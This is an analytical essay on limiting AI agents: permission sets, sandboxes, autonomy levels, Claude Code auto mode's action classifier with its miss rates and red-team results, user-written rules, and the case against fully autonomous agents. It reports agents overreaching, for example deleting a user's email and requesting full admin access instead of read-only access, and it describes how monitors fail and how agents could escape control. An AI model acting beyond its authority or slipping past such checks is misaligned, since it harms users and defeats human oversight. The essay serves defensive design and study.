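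The software stores P, the set of permitted actions, where the model can't change it. Suppose an instruction reduces the chance of an unapproved deletion to one in 1,000 for each message, independently of the others. Over 200 messages, the chance of at least one unapproved deletion is still about 18% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). If P contains no deletions and every action passes through the software, the chance is zero for any number of messages. P also has to include the actions the user wants and exclude the ones they don't, which is difficult in practice.

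### What each limit leaves uncovered

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. An agent that could read Yue's email but not delete it could still have suggested deletions. Least privilege is hard to apply when one tool does many things. Chen and colleagues point out that a mouse click can confirm a destructive operation, so permission to click covers harmless and harmful actions alike. Users also tend to grant broad access. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed almost any command.

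A sandbox is a closed environment with its own files and restricted network access. An agent can delete everything inside it without touching the user's real files. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. An agent can rewrite a program in a sandbox, but rebooking a real flight requires access to systems outside it. The protection depends on correct configuration. *Uh-Oh. Which Company's AI Model Is Reportedly a Hacker Now, Too?* (Pearl, 2026) reports that an outside testing company's misconfiguration gave a Meta model internet access during an evaluation.

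A spending cap limits financial loss without requiring any judgement about what a purchase is for. It has to cover total spending as well as each payment, or an agent with a $100 limit per payment could make 50 payments of $100 in a day. A cap doesn't prevent losses that don't appear as spending. For example, if an agent swaps a refundable ticket for a cheaper non-refundable one, the traveller pays less but loses the right to a refund.

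Designers can also let an agent act freely when the user can undo the result. Yan suggests a short countdown before a reversible action, so that the user can cancel it but doesn't have to approve it. Undoing works well for files under version control, which keeps earlier copies, but not for disclosures, because people may have read a public post before the user deletes it.

An absolute prohibition blocks a kind of action even if the user asks for it. Claude Code's automated check, for instance, is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination. To do that, a user must leave the automated mode or run the command themselves. A prohibition works only if the software recognises the forbidden action. Yan built a classifier that read the descriptions of tools and judged whether they could delete, spend, send and so on. In a simulation that banned each kind of action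 in turn, it missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Passing uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised needless interruptions to 7%. The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so these error rates may be higher than usual.

Software can also track where data came from and block actions on that basis. In the letting agency's case, a rule could stop anything derived from the tenants' bank details from reaching an outside recipient, whatever the folder was called. But as in the invoice case, tracking can't by itself distinguish a harmless summary from a copy, so people will want exceptions. The software also loses track when data passes through a service that doesn't record where it came from.

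The user needs a working stop control in case the other limits fail. Yue's messages to the agent were only more text for the model to act on. A stop control has to end the program itself, withdraw its access to the user's accounts, and be reachable from anywhere. Stopping an agent halfway can also cause harm. For example, a user who stops an agent after it cancels a flight but before it books the replacement is left without a flight.

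None of these limits would have affected the agent's hidden choice in the flight run, which was to price only the 15:40. The agent needed its search and pricing tools, and using them spent no money and changed nothing. Limits can prevent harm that someone has described in advance, but an agent that stays within them may still not ask how late the customer wants to fly.

### Five levels of autonomy

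Designers must also decide how much to involve the user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts this scale in its method for rating the risks of agents that companies build for themselves. It traces the general idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The last column applies the five levels to the flight run.

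| Level | User's role | What the user does | In the flight run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and decides, and calls on the agent for help | The customer compares the flights and asks the agent to summarise the fare rules |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The customer picks two flights and the agent prices them |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads | The agent asks how late the customer is willing to fly |
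| 4 | Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck, needs a password or proposes a consequential action | The agent picks the 15:40 and asks for a yes |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can press an emergency off-switch | The agent changes the booking and reports it |

The agent in the flight run therefore worked at level 4. Feng and colleagues use the example of a research report to show how this differs from level 3. A level 4 agent chooses a format and asks the user to confirm it, while a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report.

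The scale doesn't measure how much harm an agent can do. Another of their examples is an agent that runs unsupervised in the background but can use only a calculator, so it has a lot of autonomy and very little power. Constrained autonomy is meant to give a similar combination with more useful tools. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also separates independence from permission, and one of its levels lets an agent act alone "within a bounded authority envelope".

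The levels describe how an agent is designed, but people may use it differently. An approver who accepts every request without reading it is in effect an observer. Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent will operate, and that developers renew the certificate when they add tools. To find that level, testers would first let the agent work alone, then increase the user's involvement until the agent succeeded often enough. This test fits poorly with the paper's main claim that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability, because a capable agent that would normally consult its user might finish the test alone and count as level 5.

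### How Claude Code's auto mode checks actions

Some actions are too risky to allow automatically but too frequent to ask the user about each time. Claude Code's auto mode gives these decisions to a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. File reads and searches don't need a check, and neither do edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later through version control. The classifier checks nearly all other actions before they run, including shell commands and web requests. Users' narrow permission rules still apply, but auto mode suspends very broad ones.

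The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of tool calls because they may contain a prompt injection. A separate filter screens those results and warns the agent about suspicious ones. In Anthropic's tests, including the removed text made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Without that text, however, the classifier often can't determine where something came from. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job in a list or invented it. A later version also receives some facts about the agent's environment, such as whether code is being sent somewhere public.

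The classifier has more than 20 default rules for what to block, covering irreversible destruction, sending data outside, weakening security, relying on untrusted sources and bypassing review on shared systems. It treats whatever the agent decided for itself as unauthorised. If the user says "clean up old branches", for example, the agent may not delete the copies on a shared server, because the user may have meant only the local ones. When an Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control, and auto mode detected the mismatch.

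When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In a mode that can't ask the user, it ends the run.

The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it would block the action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on its employees' real actions and on artificial attempts to leak data.

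| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 tested) | Real overeager actions missed (52 tested) | Artificial data leaks missed (1,000 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents about 810 needless blocks per 10,000 harmless actions but lets through more of the dangerous ones. The 17% amounts to about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

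### Red-team tests and real sessions

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks red-teaming the classifier, inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to find weaknesses. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets of attacks, the share that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

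The improved classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks that the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. If the original missed 12% of this set too, the improved one would miss about 8% (0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88%). Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks. Apollo designed the attacks to find failures, so these rates don't show how often the classifier fails in ordinary use.

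An independent test of prompt injection provides less evidence about auto mode. With auto mode on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, but only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without it, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of that result.

Anthropic also compared real sessions under manual approval and auto mode from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and the accounts had opted in to data use. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A grade of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live company database. Under manual approval, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contained harm graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% under auto mode.

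This doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference, because Anthropic didn't randomly assign users to the two modes. The company recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual group may have included more dangerous work.

Comparing only flagged sessions can also make equally harmful modes appear to differ. Suppose each mode has 1,000 sessions, six of which involve serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions is 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. It could compare the modes much better by assigning new users a default mode at random and counting serious harm across all their sessions. All these results come from Claude Code, a programming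 tool, but in October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps.

### Rules that users write for themselves

Users could also set their own limits. Yan tested this in the simulated day, where seven of the agent's 18 actions were overreach, or actions beyond the task. One group of the study's 113 participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Another group decided on every action, and a third had an automated reviewer, which allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant.

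| Who decided | Participants | Overreach blocked | Average requests | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| An automated reviewer and the participant | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The participant's own rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference wasn't reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the gap between rules and per-action approval was similar in the original sample, at 25.0 points.

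The rules gave weak protection mainly because most of them left the decision to the participant. Of the 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically. The agent asked 56 times about an action that the participant had earlier said it should never take, and participants approved 24 of these requests.

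The four categories were too broad for some decisions. A ban on spending, for instance, would have blocked an airport ride the user had requested. That breadth doesn't explain why 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for private information, where both actions were overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing useful. They may have chosen it because they couldn't know which requests would come up. Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules during use. If a user keeps approving messages to one recipient, for example, it could offer to allow messages to that person and keep asking about everyone else.

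Yan's results don't contradict Anthropic's finding that an automated reviewer did better than paid testers, although the 59.6% and 53.9% seem to show people doing better. Yan's reviewer could only allow an action or pass it on to participants. It passed on all seven overreach actions, with three false alarms among the 11 necessary actions, but participants then approved nearly half of the overreach actions. This was a very small test of detection, since the reviewer made only one decision per action.

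People blocked a much larger share of bad actions in Yan's study than in Anthropic's. This is most likely because unwanted requests were far more frequent in Yan's study, which gave people reason to stay suspicious, and because the requests were written in plain language. Technical expertise probably doesn't explain the difference, since Yan excluded people who worked in software and Anthropic hired professional testers.

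The two studies also measure slightly different abilities. Approving a clearly dangerous command is almost always a mistake, but approving an unrequested $12 travel insurance policy isn't necessarily one, because a reasonable person might welcome it.

### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that risks grow as people hand over control. They divide agents into five levels by how much of the program the model controls. At the first four levels, developers write the functions the agent can use, so they can, for example, prevent it from communicating with outsiders. At the fifth, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own code "beyond predefined constraints", and could therefore create processes that escape or override human control. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear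 benefit that would justify building such agents, and recommend semi-autonomous ones.

They recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Crews rushed to their bombers before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. They also answer the objection that artificial general intelligence would be fully autonomous and could help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. In their view, people should keep some control over such a system too.

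The argument's scope depends on what counts as full autonomy. The paper's table of levels counts any agent that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous. That includes a coding agent in a sealed sandbox, so by the paper's argument developers shouldn't build one. The definition in the text excludes this agent because the sandbox is a predefined constraint. That definition fits the argument better, since the danger comes from escaping control. Writing code is a poor measure of danger by itself. An agent that can't program but has unrestricted access to a bank account, another of the paper's examples, could do far more damage than one that programs in a sandbox.

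On this reading, the paper is compatible with constrained autonomy. Feng and colleagues also accept that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They say developers might justify it where human involvement could make the result worse because the information is too complex for people to follow, or where a closed environment could keep the agent's actions from affecting the outside world.

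The missile case supports human control where people have independent evidence. The staff could compare warning systems, but someone approving an agent's command often sees only what the agent provides. If that person approves almost everything, an enforced limit on the agent may protect them better than asking for approval. Their judgement is still valuable for consequential decisions that they have the time and information to assess, and making those decisions themselves preserves their autonomy.

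Microsoft has taken a similar position on its own models. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* rejects "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy" in favour of AI within limits. On 14 September 2026, the company published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

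*Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes a draft code that sets behavioural boundaries for Microsoft's in-house models. Revell reports that the draft is meant to keep people in meaningful control of the development of superintelligence.

Training Microsoft's models to follow the code wouldn't make it an enforced limit. In the notation above, an instruction changes the state s, training changes the rule π that picks actions, and a limit changes the permitted set P. Unlike an instruction, training can't be lost in compaction, but a trained model can still choose a forbidden action. Training could still make enforced limits more effective, because permission systems have gaps and a model that has learned to respect a limit's purpose is less likely to exploit them.

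### Whether an automated reviewer has to be explainable

An automated reviewer is itself a model, and people may need to understand its decisions. The first stage of auto mode's classifier gives no reasons when it allows an action. Yan notes earlier criticism that automated review is opaque, and a user might fairly object to replacing their own judgement with approvals that come without reasons.

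Users most need a reason when the reviewer blocks something they want. A useful explanation would include the rule and what would change the decision: "You asked the agent to clean up branches, but didn't mention the shared ones. If you want it to delete those too, you can tell it so." Users may seldom need to know why the reviewer let the agent run a routine test.

Someone investigating a harmful approval will not always have the classifier's reasoning to read. In Anthropic's test on real overeager actions, the first stage missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%. About three-fifths of the misses therefore occurred at the second stage, which reasons before it decides. For the rest, the only record is a one-word answer. Even the written reasoning may not reflect how the classifier reached its decision, just as an agent's account of its own actions may be inaccurate.

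A classifier that reviews an agent's actions is easier to investigate than the agent itself. It makes one decision from a fixed input and changes nothing itself, so a developer can repeat the decision as often as necessary. Suppose the classifier allowed an agent to overwrite a colleague's work after the user said "tidy this up". The developer could remove that sentence and check whether the classifier still allowed the action. Counterfactual explanations and attribution suit this kind of system much better than they suit a long agent run. To use them, the operator has to keep the exact input, the model's version and the rules in force at the time.

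Fixed limits are even easier to explain. If a sandbox refuses to open a file because it is outside the project folder, that is the whole reason, and the explanation is faithful by construction, as MYCIN's were. An automated reviewer can make finer distinctions, but its operator should be able to reconstruct a disputed decision and give the user a way to challenge it. For actions that could cause serious harm, the operator could also require written reasons before every approval, though this would add some delay.
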